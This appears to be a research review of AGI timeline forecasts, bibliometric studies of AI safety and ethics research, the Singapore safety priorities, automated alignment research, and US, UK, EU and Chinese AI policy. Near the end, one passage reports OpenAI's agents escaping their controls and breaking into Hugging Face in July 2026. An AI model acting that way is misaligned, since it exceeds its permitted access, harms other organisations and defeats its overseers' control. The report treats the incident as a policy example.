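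With at most 18 people in the industry group, gaps of this size could easily be chance. But neither pair of averages suggests that working for a company makes someone expect AGI through current methods. Safety researchers stood out, averaging 1.86 on the first statement and 3.57 on the second. There were only about ten of them, and most came through a single fellowship programme.

These surveys fit with the interviews once frontier laboratories are distinguished from the rest of industry. An engineer who builds fraud detection for a bank works in industry but has no more access to unreleased frontier models than a professor does. LEAP's industry group includes technical staff from frontier laboratories, but also people from other companies. The split that Field and colleagues found may therefore be between a few laboratories and everyone else, including most companies.

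The questions also differed. Field and colleagues asked whether the path to automated AI research looked clear, while LEAP's questions were about measurable results, such as the share of Americans' working time that AI would assist by 2030. Two people can agree on those numbers and disagree about whether a machine could run a research project. Similarly, groups that differ little on many practical questions could still differ widely on AGI.

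AI Impacts has the largest sample. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 answers after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that the sample probably underrepresents staff at frontier laboratories, who matter most for this comparison, because their employers publish less and less in those places. Corporate secrecy therefore makes it harder to find out what company researchers believe, as well as what they discover.

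AI Impacts' surveys help to answer an old complaint about AGI forecasts, that they put AGI about the same number of years away whenever they are made. An analysis of past predictions found a tendency to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, though it covered few predictions. In the surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. A constant wait would have moved the expected date eight years later between 2016 and 2024, but the date moved 19 years earlier. The researchers surveyed may still be wrong, but they have been responding to something, and their estimates changed most between 2022 and 2023, around the time of ChatGPT's release.

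### Company leaders and independent forecasters

The widest gap in forecasts is between the leaders of frontier laboratories and nearly everyone else. According to Murphy and colleagues, these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, much sooner than most of the panel. Some of the leaders' statements are vaguer than a forecast. In early 2025, according to the AFP journalist Tom Barfield, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could come as early as 2026. Amodei's statement gives the early end of a range but not the middle. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that its new Astra model might begin the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

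Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off", according to Fortune. He thinks even their warnings about danger serve to suggest that only they can be trusted with the technology. Company leaders have a financial interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon, but they also see results that outsiders don't, so their interest is a reason to give their predictions less weight but not to ignore them.

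Murphy and colleagues tried to measure how many experts agree with the leaders. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, which came closest to the leaders' claims, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, and the first edition of the report presented these figures as probabilities.

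An online post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that even the survey's slow scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, AI completes about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee in some homes. Respondents who expected hardly any progress had no option that described their view, and the ambitious starting point may have pulled everyone's answers upward. One of the report's co-authors replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

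The other, more serious objection was that the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first is certain the panel will be divided, while the second is unsure what AI will be able to do. The institute accepted this and corrected the wording. In its 2026 question about AGI, it asked for a probability directly, so the objection doesn't apply to the 80% figure or the 2050 median.

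Commercial interest can't explain every early forecast for AGI. The AI Futures Project has no model to sell, and its forecasts, which it keeps revising, are as early as those of company leaders.

- When the group began work on its scenario AI 2027 in summer 2024, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2027. By April 2025 it was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.
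- In December 2025 the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.
- In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the AI Futures Project said its timelines had become slightly shorter again.
- In November 2026 it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references.

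Some of these dates are for an intelligence explosion and others are for the automation of coding, so they don't form a single series. Still, the group moved its dates later twice and earlier three times in just over two years. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but few people can redesign a research programme that often.

Events in 2026 suggest that the LEAP experts have underestimated near-term AI progress. The spring survey asked them about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

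The median expert expected METR's time horizon to reach eight hours only by 2030. One company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed assumed for planning purposes that it would double every four months. At that rate, it would grow from about three hours to eight in under six months.

Mathematics moved quickly too. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about 14 years before that date, if the proof stands. Both examples involve work that a computer can score or check, and current training methods do best on such work. They are good evidence that AI will program and prove theorems sooner than the panel expected, but weaker evidence about the many jobs in LEAP's definition where success is harder to measure.

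### A deadline of uncertain date

If a safety project takes L years and must be finished before AGI arrives to be useful, its expected value is its value on completion multiplied by the chance that AGI takes longer than L years.

Suppose a five-year project runs from January 2027 to December 2031. If a researcher takes company leaders' statements to mean a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, the project has at most an even chance of finishing before AGI. LEAP's figures give better odds. They put an 80% chance on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI has arrived and, if it does, a 25% chance on it agreeing by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, so the project has at least an 80% chance of finishing first.

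The 20% is approximate because it is the product of two medians, each taken from experts' separate answers, and it need not match the median of the experts' own combined forecasts. The panel's date is also when experts agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after the system is built. Company leaders don't all use LEAP's definition of AGI, so part of the difference between 50% and 20% comes from differing definitions.

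Comparing the long project with shorter ones also requires assuming that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, stays constant. Under that assumption, the chance is about 21% based on the leaders' dates and 1.7% based on the panel's.

| | 50% chance of AGI by 2029 | 20% chance of AGI by 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a one-year project finishes first | 79% | 98% |
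| Chance that a five-year project finishes first | 31% | 92% |
| Value a five-year project needs to match five one-year projects in a row, in units of one short project | 8.4 | 5.2 |

If AGI were never coming, the five-year project would need to be worth five short ones. The panel's dates hardly change that figure, but the leaders' dates raise it by two-thirds. Someone who accepts the early dates should therefore drop many long projects that a colleague with later dates would be right to pursue, even if they agree on each project's scientific merit.

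If AGI comes early, university research is affected more than company research because much of it is slow. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 may finish in 2032, and a new professor needs several more years to build a research group. A company can move its staff to another question within weeks. Early dates favour testing and repairing the models that companies already have, while later dates leave time to look for a different kind of AI or a theory of why current models behave as they do. Academics who doubt that scaling will lead to AGI have two reasons to choose the slower work, since they expect AGI to take longer and to require new methods.

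Long projects can still be worthwhile despite the figures in the table. Some results remain useful after AGI arrives, so a project that finishes late can still have value. An additional long project may also be more valuable when most other people have turned to short ones. AI assistance could also shorten the work. If it cut the five-year project to two and a half years, the chance of finishing before AGI arrives, based on the leaders' dates, would rise from 31% to 56%. That help is most likely to be available if progress is fast, which is also when the researcher most needs it.

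Dividing a long project into parts that are useful on their own reduces the risk without requiring anyone to settle when AGI will arrive. Suppose the five-year project will be worth five units in total. If all the value comes at the end, its expected value on the leaders' dates is about 1.6 units. If researchers can deliver one usable unit each year, perhaps a test for a different kind of failure each time, the expected value is about 2.6. On the panel's dates the gain is small, from 4.6 to 4.8, so a researcher who overestimated the chance of early AGI loses little by working this way. However, some research can't be divided. Half of a proof may be worth nothing, and a theory of how models acquire their goals may be useless until most of it is complete.

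## Who works on AI safety, and on which problems

Researchers choose safety questions based only partly on when they expect AGI. Published papers give a rough picture of which questions safety researchers work on and who employs them, though that picture depends on how safety is defined. Many people who study harm from AI call their subject ethics rather than safety, and they mostly write papers with one another.

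### Counting safety research

The broadest count is *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project. It found that about 45,000 articles on AI safety were published between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 online post, uses a narrower definition and covers only three leading machine-learning conferences. It lists 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 accepted between 2019 and 2026, or 4.2%. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found much higher shares by looking only at generative AI papers from 11 prominent organisations.

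| Count | What it includes as safety | Papers it divides by | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Alignment, robustness, explainability, unwanted bias | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Safety of advanced models, but not fairness or general reliability | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety, reliability and ethics, before and after release | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | 16% for companies, 12% for universities |

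The narrow definition in the second row gives a larger share than the broad one in the first because the two counts are divided by different totals. The second total includes only papers from three selective conferences, which publish a small part of AI research. Those papers are also more recent on average, from years when safety had become a popular subject.

The counts still depend heavily on how safety research is defined. ETO counts research meant to ensure that AI systems work in real use with few harmful side effects. This includes, for example, a study of racial bias in a credit-scoring program, which the conference count would put in a separate category for ethics and fairness. ETO leaves out most policy research and most arguments about what AI ought to value, such as an article defending utilitarianism. It does include methods for making a model follow utilitarian values.

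The choice of definition and database also changes who appears to lead the field. In ETO's *AI safety* tables for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon comes first with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). Only two companies are among the ten most productive organisations. The top ten companies include Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Both publish many reports on their own websites, and academic databases can miss these reports. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in the database they used, and had to collect them from the company's site.

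Nonprofit organisations are more visible under the narrow definition. Among the safety organisations tracked in the conference count, MATS, a fellowship programme that trains new safety researchers, led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal research institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). But only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers that could be checked had a link to any tracked organisation or funder. The rest presumably came mostly from ordinary university departments and companies without a well-known safety team. Nonprofits also publish much of their work as reports and blog posts, which the count excludes.

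Safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a tracked organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth came from people outside the established safety groups. Some of the growth may also be relabelling, because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and researchers can present the same robustness work as safety once safety is popular.

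### What companies and universities publish

Strauss and colleagues compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They found 795 safety and reliability papers from the universities and 383 from the companies. The companies published fewer papers of every kind, which is why safety made up a larger share of their output.

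OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also each received more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. OpenAI's true total is probably much higher, because the data leave out its paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations.

Companies and academics both publish safety research, but they concentrate on different parts of it. The companies' most influential papers are about alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, and about testing models, usually before release. Academics produce most of the research on ethics and bias.

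Strauss and colleagues are most concerned about harm that appears after release, when people use a model at work or at home. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight risky uses or effects, and found these words in about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The overall gap is small, but there are larger differences between topics. The table converts five of their counts into rates.

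| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 4 | 4 |

Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, but on misinformation at only about a third of the universities' rate. Customers notice wrong answers and may stop paying, so a company that reduces errors keeps much of the benefit. Misinformation mostly harms people who aren't the company's customers. We would expect this pattern if companies choose research partly for its appropriability, meaning how much of the benefit they can keep, though the company figures are based on only 6 to 24 papers per topic.

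The search words are also crude. A paper that mentions hospitals counts as medical even if it describes a new tool for doctors, and only about a quarter of the medical papers were about safety. The rates are therefore a better measure of which subjects each group writes about than of how carefully it studies the risks.

Academics have trouble studying the effects of released models because the companies hold the records of what users asked and what the models replied. Sharing evidence of manipulation or bias from those records may expose a company to lawsuits. But companies have recently begun to publish more about their users. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, observe that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concentrated until very recently on what their models can do, and cite studies of real users from 2025 and 2026. Strauss and colleagues' data end too early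 to include most of these studies.

Sorting papers by employer can also make the division look sharper than it is. Strauss and colleagues were surprised by how few papers companies and universities wrote together. Yet in the conference count, DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers but led only 42, so they more often helped with someone else's project than led their own.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

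The safety community grew partly out of philosophers' worries that people might lose control of a very capable AI. AI ethics research deals with fairness, accountability and the present social effects of AI. It became prominent when automated systems began making documented mistakes about people. Some ethics researchers object that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

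Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They then linked researchers who had written a paper together, excluding anyone with only one paper in the collection.

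Roytburg and Miller assigned people to communities by the keywords in their papers and found that about 83% of co-authorship links joined two people from the same community. Their percentages for each community imply that the figure would have been about 50% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to community. However, the method makes some separation inevitable, because writing a safety paper together moves both co-authors toward the safety side.

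The communities also overlap more than the 83% suggests. Of the 4,564 researchers in the network, 2,328 had a record that matched keywords from both lists. The percentages add up only if the calculation assigns each of them to a single community. Some may have only mentioned fairness in a safety paper, but others presumably work on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also examined the chains of co-authors that connect the two communities. For example, a safety researcher might have written a paper with someone who also wrote one with an ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of researchers, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest chains between the communities, and the best-connected 5% were on 88%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the communities depends on a few people and could easily break down.

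Their check weakens this conclusion. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% were still on 53% of the chains and the top 5% on 86%. Nearly all the concentration therefore comes from a general feature of the network, which is that a few people have a great many co-authors. They could connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is better evidence of separation. The two communities are further apart than chance would put them, but not by a huge margin.

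### Different people, similar problems

People who never write together may still be working on the same problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what the AI ethics and AI safety communities write about. It covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from earlier surveys, laboratories and individual researchers. One author labelled the risks and remedies in each paper.

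Research on AI ethics and research on AI safety overlap substantially. Both study how to explain a model's output, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, and how to stop malicious use, but they often approach these problems differently. When a program refuses someone a loan, an ethics researcher may ask whether the applicant learns enough to get a different answer next time. A safety researcher is more likely to look inside the model for the computations that produced the answer.

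Each community also has subjects that the other hardly studies. Ethics researchers, for instance, study facial recognition and the use of algorithms to manage workers, while safety researchers study self-improving systems and collusion between AI agents.

Despite the overlap, few papers discuss the other field in any depth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna score each paper on how seriously it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields. They put 95.4% of the papers in a category they call disengagement. Only 59 papers scored well on both.

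The disengagement category includes every paper with low scores on both scales, even those with no particular reason to discuss the other field, such as a safety paper about making an image classifier cope with fog. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers at least mentioned the other field. Open hostility was rare, with 26 ethics papers and six safety papers rejecting the other side's view of the problem.

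Researchers who ignore the other field can still do damage when their remedy causes a problem that the other field studies. Filtering toxic language out of a model's replies, for example, can make the model work less well for marginalised groups. Protecting the privacy of training data can make it harder to protect a model against deliberate attempts to fool it. Researchers who study only one effect can miss the trade-off. None of the 59 papers that combined the two fields dealt with protecting models against such attempts, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Work that combines the fields is mostly about which values a model should follow, and seldom about engineering.

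### Doubts about other people's evidence

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them, mainly to learn why researchers in a field meant to protect people so rarely run studies with human participants. The answers also showed some distrust between companies and outsiders.

Three interviewees questioned the rigour or neutrality of company research. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit, said that companies have a commercial reason to make their models seem robust, and that others accept their results because they assume the companies have the best scientists. By contrast, a student working on technical safety said that people in AI safety are probably prejudiced against academic work because they think much of the good research has come from elsewhere.

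These interviews are weak evidence of mutual distrust. The remark about prejudice against academics is one person's impression of what other people think, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. Most participants came through a single conference on safe and ethical AI, so people who avoid the other community altogether were less likely to take part. The doubts about companies have some independent support, since former DeepMind employees say the company held back work in which its own models did worse.

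The survey is more informative about methods. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did. Compared with researchers who took a social-science approach, they also saw less advantage in studying people over running automated tests. Some of their reasons were good. A study with human participants takes months, and the company may have replaced the model by the time it ends. Several interviewees also thought that existing studies of this kind were badly designed.

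Cost also affects which problems researchers study. One interviewee lost a grant and gave up a neuroscience study of people working with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. On these figures, the neuroscience study would have cost as much as 300 computational papers, so academics who can't afford frontier training runs may not be able to afford expensive user studies either.

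Supervisors and funders can add to the pressure. One doctoral student described fitting the questions they cared about into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research, because their supervisor was interested only in benchmarks and AGI. Bo and colleagues also point to grant programmes run by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute that mainly invited technical work on alignment. One interviewee thought that even at a conference for both communities, "the safety groups have money and presence."

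### The Singapore lists

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI contributed, along with academics from China, North America and Europe and members of government testing bodies. Eight academics wrote the first draft of the priorities, using more than a dozen earlier research agendas, and the participants commented on it.

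The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) divides technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", in which developers gain from sharing results even with competitors. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. In AI, these areas include methods for verifying how a system behaves and agreed thresholds for when a risk requires action.

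A second meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with contributors from 13 countries. It keeps the broad structure of the first edition, and both call for research on loss of control, on the wider effects of AI on society, and on secure facilities for testing models. The new edition puts more emphasis on how societies can withstand harm from AI. It also examines the risks of autonomous agents, which have a companion report, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026).

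The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 groups its topics without ranking them, and it is easier to agree on which topics to list than on how much to spend on each. It also leaves out policy research, where companies and governments would have had more to disagree about. The papers people publish are better evidence of their priorities. In the conference count, 657 papers are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but only 53 are about monitoring and nine about control, which in that count means limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model can do.

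Researchers may disagree less about which risks are serious than about how to study them. Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate four risks, including biased decisions, the loss of human skills and human extinction. Technical, social and policy researchers gave similar ratings for severity, although policy researchers thought the risks were closer. If that holds outside this sample, a shared list of topics would settle the easier question, but researchers would still have to agree on what counts as good evidence.

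There is little sign so far that the Singapore lists have changed what anyone funds. Contributors to the 2025 edition took part as individuals, so they didn't commit their employers to anything. The especially fast rise in safety's share of conference papers between 2023 and 2024 came before the first meeting. A single large funder can probably do more to redirect research. In the conference count, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, in their acknowledgements, while only ten credit the next most frequently named philanthropic funder.

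The lists could still have a slower effect, for example if officials use them to justify a budget. Strauss and colleagues' data provide a baseline for checking this, because they end a month before the first Singapore meeting. Repeating their count for later years would show whether companies now publish more about the effects of released models, which both editions call for. An increase wouldn't prove that the lists caused it, since the past year's lawsuits and security incidents gave companies other reasons to study the subject.

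### Safety research by AI agents

The amount of safety research may soon depend less on how many people do it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that carry out alignment research. If agents can do a useful part of this work, the organizations with the best models and the most compute can do more of it. For now, those organizations are the frontier laboratories.

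Academics already rely on company models for simpler research tasks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used OpenAI's models to score about 3,500 papers and to analyse the 163 that engaged with or drew on the other field. They could do this because OpenAI sold access to the models. A university group that wanted hundreds of agents to run alignment experiments would have to pay for far more computing, and a company might keep its most capable research agents for its own use. Even with capable agents, the group would also need the company's permission to experiment on a closed model's internals.

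Automation could also affect the choice of topics. Agents are best suited to experiments that a computer can run and score, which are already relatively cheap. They can't recruit patients for a clinical study or spend a year watching how a chatbot changes the way a school works. If computational papers become even cheaper while a study of people still costs $300,000, researchers and funders will have even more reason to prefer them.

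Companies have good reasons to use AI agents for safety research. Agents can start studying a new model before its release, when outsiders have no access to it, and automated research may be the only safety research fast enough to keep up if AI also speeds up model development. But a company that uses a model to study its own faults needs some way to find the errors the model makes both as researcher and as subject. A university could check a sample of the results using people or a rival company's model, provided the company shared its experiments as well as its conclusions.

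## What governments want from AI and whom they learn from

When safety researchers find a fault in a company's model, they can't order the company to fix it, but a government can. Whether it does depends on what else officials want from AI and on who explains the fault to them.

### Five aims in different orders

Official AI policies usually combine five aims: economic growth, an advantage over rival states, jobs, protection from harm that AI already causes, and prevention of catastrophe. A new data centre helps with the first two, but the aims sometimes conflict. For example, requiring companies to test a model for months before release may prevent a catastrophe but slow growth. Published strategies show which aims officials put first, but they are better evidence of a government's message than of its spending.

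The United States puts competition with other countries first. In January 2025 Donald Trump signed an order making it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The White House released its AI Action Plan in July. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan also addresses catastrophic risks by backing research into how models work and tests of whether they could help someone build a weapon. The White House gave less weight to present harms, and asked NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

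The European Union wants to protect people from AI's harms while also promoting growth. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, aims to encourage the use of AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. In April 2025 the European Commission published a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. In November 2025 it proposed postponing many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants.

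Britain put growth first in its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan, and the government backed all 50 of his recommendations. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, treated safety partly as a condition for growth, writing to a committee chair that Britain couldn't seize AI's opportunities without reducing its risks (UK Parliament, 2025).

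In August 2025, China's State Council set targets for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% use in key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also told officials to assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation toward creating jobs. China's binding rules on AI-generated content protect the Communist Party's control of information as well as the public. European and Chinese officials who promise "safe" AI may therefore have quite different harms in mind.

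Governments also disagree internally. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although the White House wanted fewer state rules. Texas, which has a Republican governor, and California both passed AI laws that year. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Even a single official can support some AI rules and oppose others, as Gavin Newsom, California's governor, did when he vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later.

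### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and each renamed its institute in 2025. Critics saw the new names as a retreat from safety. The institutes' work changed less than that criticism suggests, and the changes differed between the two countries.

Kyle announced the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich that February. In his letter, he listed risks it would study, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the institute first launched, ministers had given it a much wider range, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI. The renamed institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, according to eWeek's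 *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", while Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). Most of its research already dealt with dangerous capabilities, so Hogarth was broadly right about the research. But dropping bias from the remit still matters, because the institute has access to unreleased models that few bias researchers can get. Kyle's list omits loss of control, yet the institute went on funding alignment research, so the list doesn't cover all of its work.

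The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, objected to the institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory, arguing that frontier models have weaknesses that make them risky in military systems. A government that wants to buy a model for its armed forces may also be less willing to publish those weaknesses.

In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the country's AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI was also asked to look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and to defend American interests against burdensome regulation abroad, tasks that concern rivalry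 rather than safety. That September it published an unfavourable assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Much stayed the same. According to NIST (2025), CAISI remained part of NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, welcomed the news. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its spokesman MacKenzie described the change as the same core mission under a new name.

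The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the change of name. Officials who must concentrate on demonstrable risks have a reason to put off work on any risk that nobody has yet observed. In 2025, that would have included AI agents escaping their controls and attacking another company. This risk became demonstrable only by causing harm, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

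### What companies, universities and the public ask for

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of priorities across sectors, from before today's chatbots. It checked 112 statements on AI ethics, issued by organisations in 25 countries between 2016 and mid-2019, for 25 topics. Public bodies and non-profits covered more topics than companies did and engaged more with law and regulation. This is unsurprising, since companies have little reason to volunteer for legal duties and a short list of principles is easier to live up to.

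The largest recent source is the consultation on the American AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that helped run it, published 10,068 responses. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted all of them with a language model and read 45 by hand. After setting aside 485 as off-topic or too vague, they counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from what they call civil society.

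Companies agreed that the United States should lead in AI but differed on how to secure that lead, mostly in line with their business models. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted a federal law to override state AI laws. Meta, which had released its models' weights, opposed export controls on such weights, while Anthropic, which had not, wanted some restrictions. IBM preferred voluntary assessments to compulsory outside audits. Anthropic was unusual in asking for compulsory tests if models posed critical national security risks, and it wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute. Compulsory tests would have added little work for Anthropic, because it already ran such tests.

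Civil rights groups asked for bias audits and ways to appeal automated decisions, which companies rarely mentioned. University associations asked for closer cooperation with industry and also talked about competitiveness. Academics had a financial interest too, since the associations' members would benefit from federal money for that cooperation.

Carvão and colleagues' civil society category is too mixed to represent any one point of view. It includes private individuals, JPMorgan Chase, trade associations and a Microsoft engineer who wrote on his own behalf. Two language models also disagreed about respondents' general outlook in roughly 15% of the cases used to compare them. The 45 submissions the researchers read by hand are therefore better evidence than the totals, though the researchers chose which ones to read.

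*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the topics in submissions on the White House's AI plan with those in the plan itself. It finds that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns, and that individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives are less prominent. More than 90 labour, consumer and other groups had already published a rival plan. The coalition claims that large technology companies wrote the official one, according to Public Citizen's *People's AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight*.

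Similarities between the companies' requests and the plan don't prove that companies influenced it. The White House had announced its aim of dominance before anyone commented, and its request for comments mentioned data centres, chips and government purchasing. Companies then tailored their requests to fit. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic framed their proposals around national security and China, and OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages, according to Tech Brew (2025). Officials and companies may have wanted the same things. A better test would be to find requests that only companies made and the administration had not already favoured, and count how many reached the plan.

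It is also hard to judge public opinion from a consultation, because organisers influence who replies. When Australia asked for views on AI, individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms about 24%. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that in Colombia academics sent 42 of the 73 responses and civil society organisations only three. The respondents did not resemble the population in either country.

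### Who explains AI to officials

Company staff who work with unreleased models know most about what those models can do. Frazier, a lawyer who wrote an essay with the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar on turning down the laboratories, cites OpenAI's own estimate that its median researcher gets 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. The figure doesn't measure how useful that work is. Still, an official who has used only public models could easily misjudge what is possible inside the company, and the people best able to correct her have a financial interest in her decision.

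Some companies draft legislation themselves and bring it to officials. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #191*, judged it similar to a bill called the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company that drafts a safety law may well believe in it and may know which requirements are practical. But it can also leave out the requirements that would burden it most, and a legislator with a small staff may not notice.

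Written comments are easier to study than private briefings. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information that US agencies had issued about AI. They wanted to know whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, a strategy legal scholars call information capture. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

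| Commenter | Citations, compared with a business comment of equal length | Research articles cited, compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade association | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites, compared with almost ten for a university comment. This is evidence against information capture through public comments, but weaker evidence about who has the most influence. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave the legal argument to them. An engineer who describes her company's own system may also give regulators valuable information without having a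 paper to cite.

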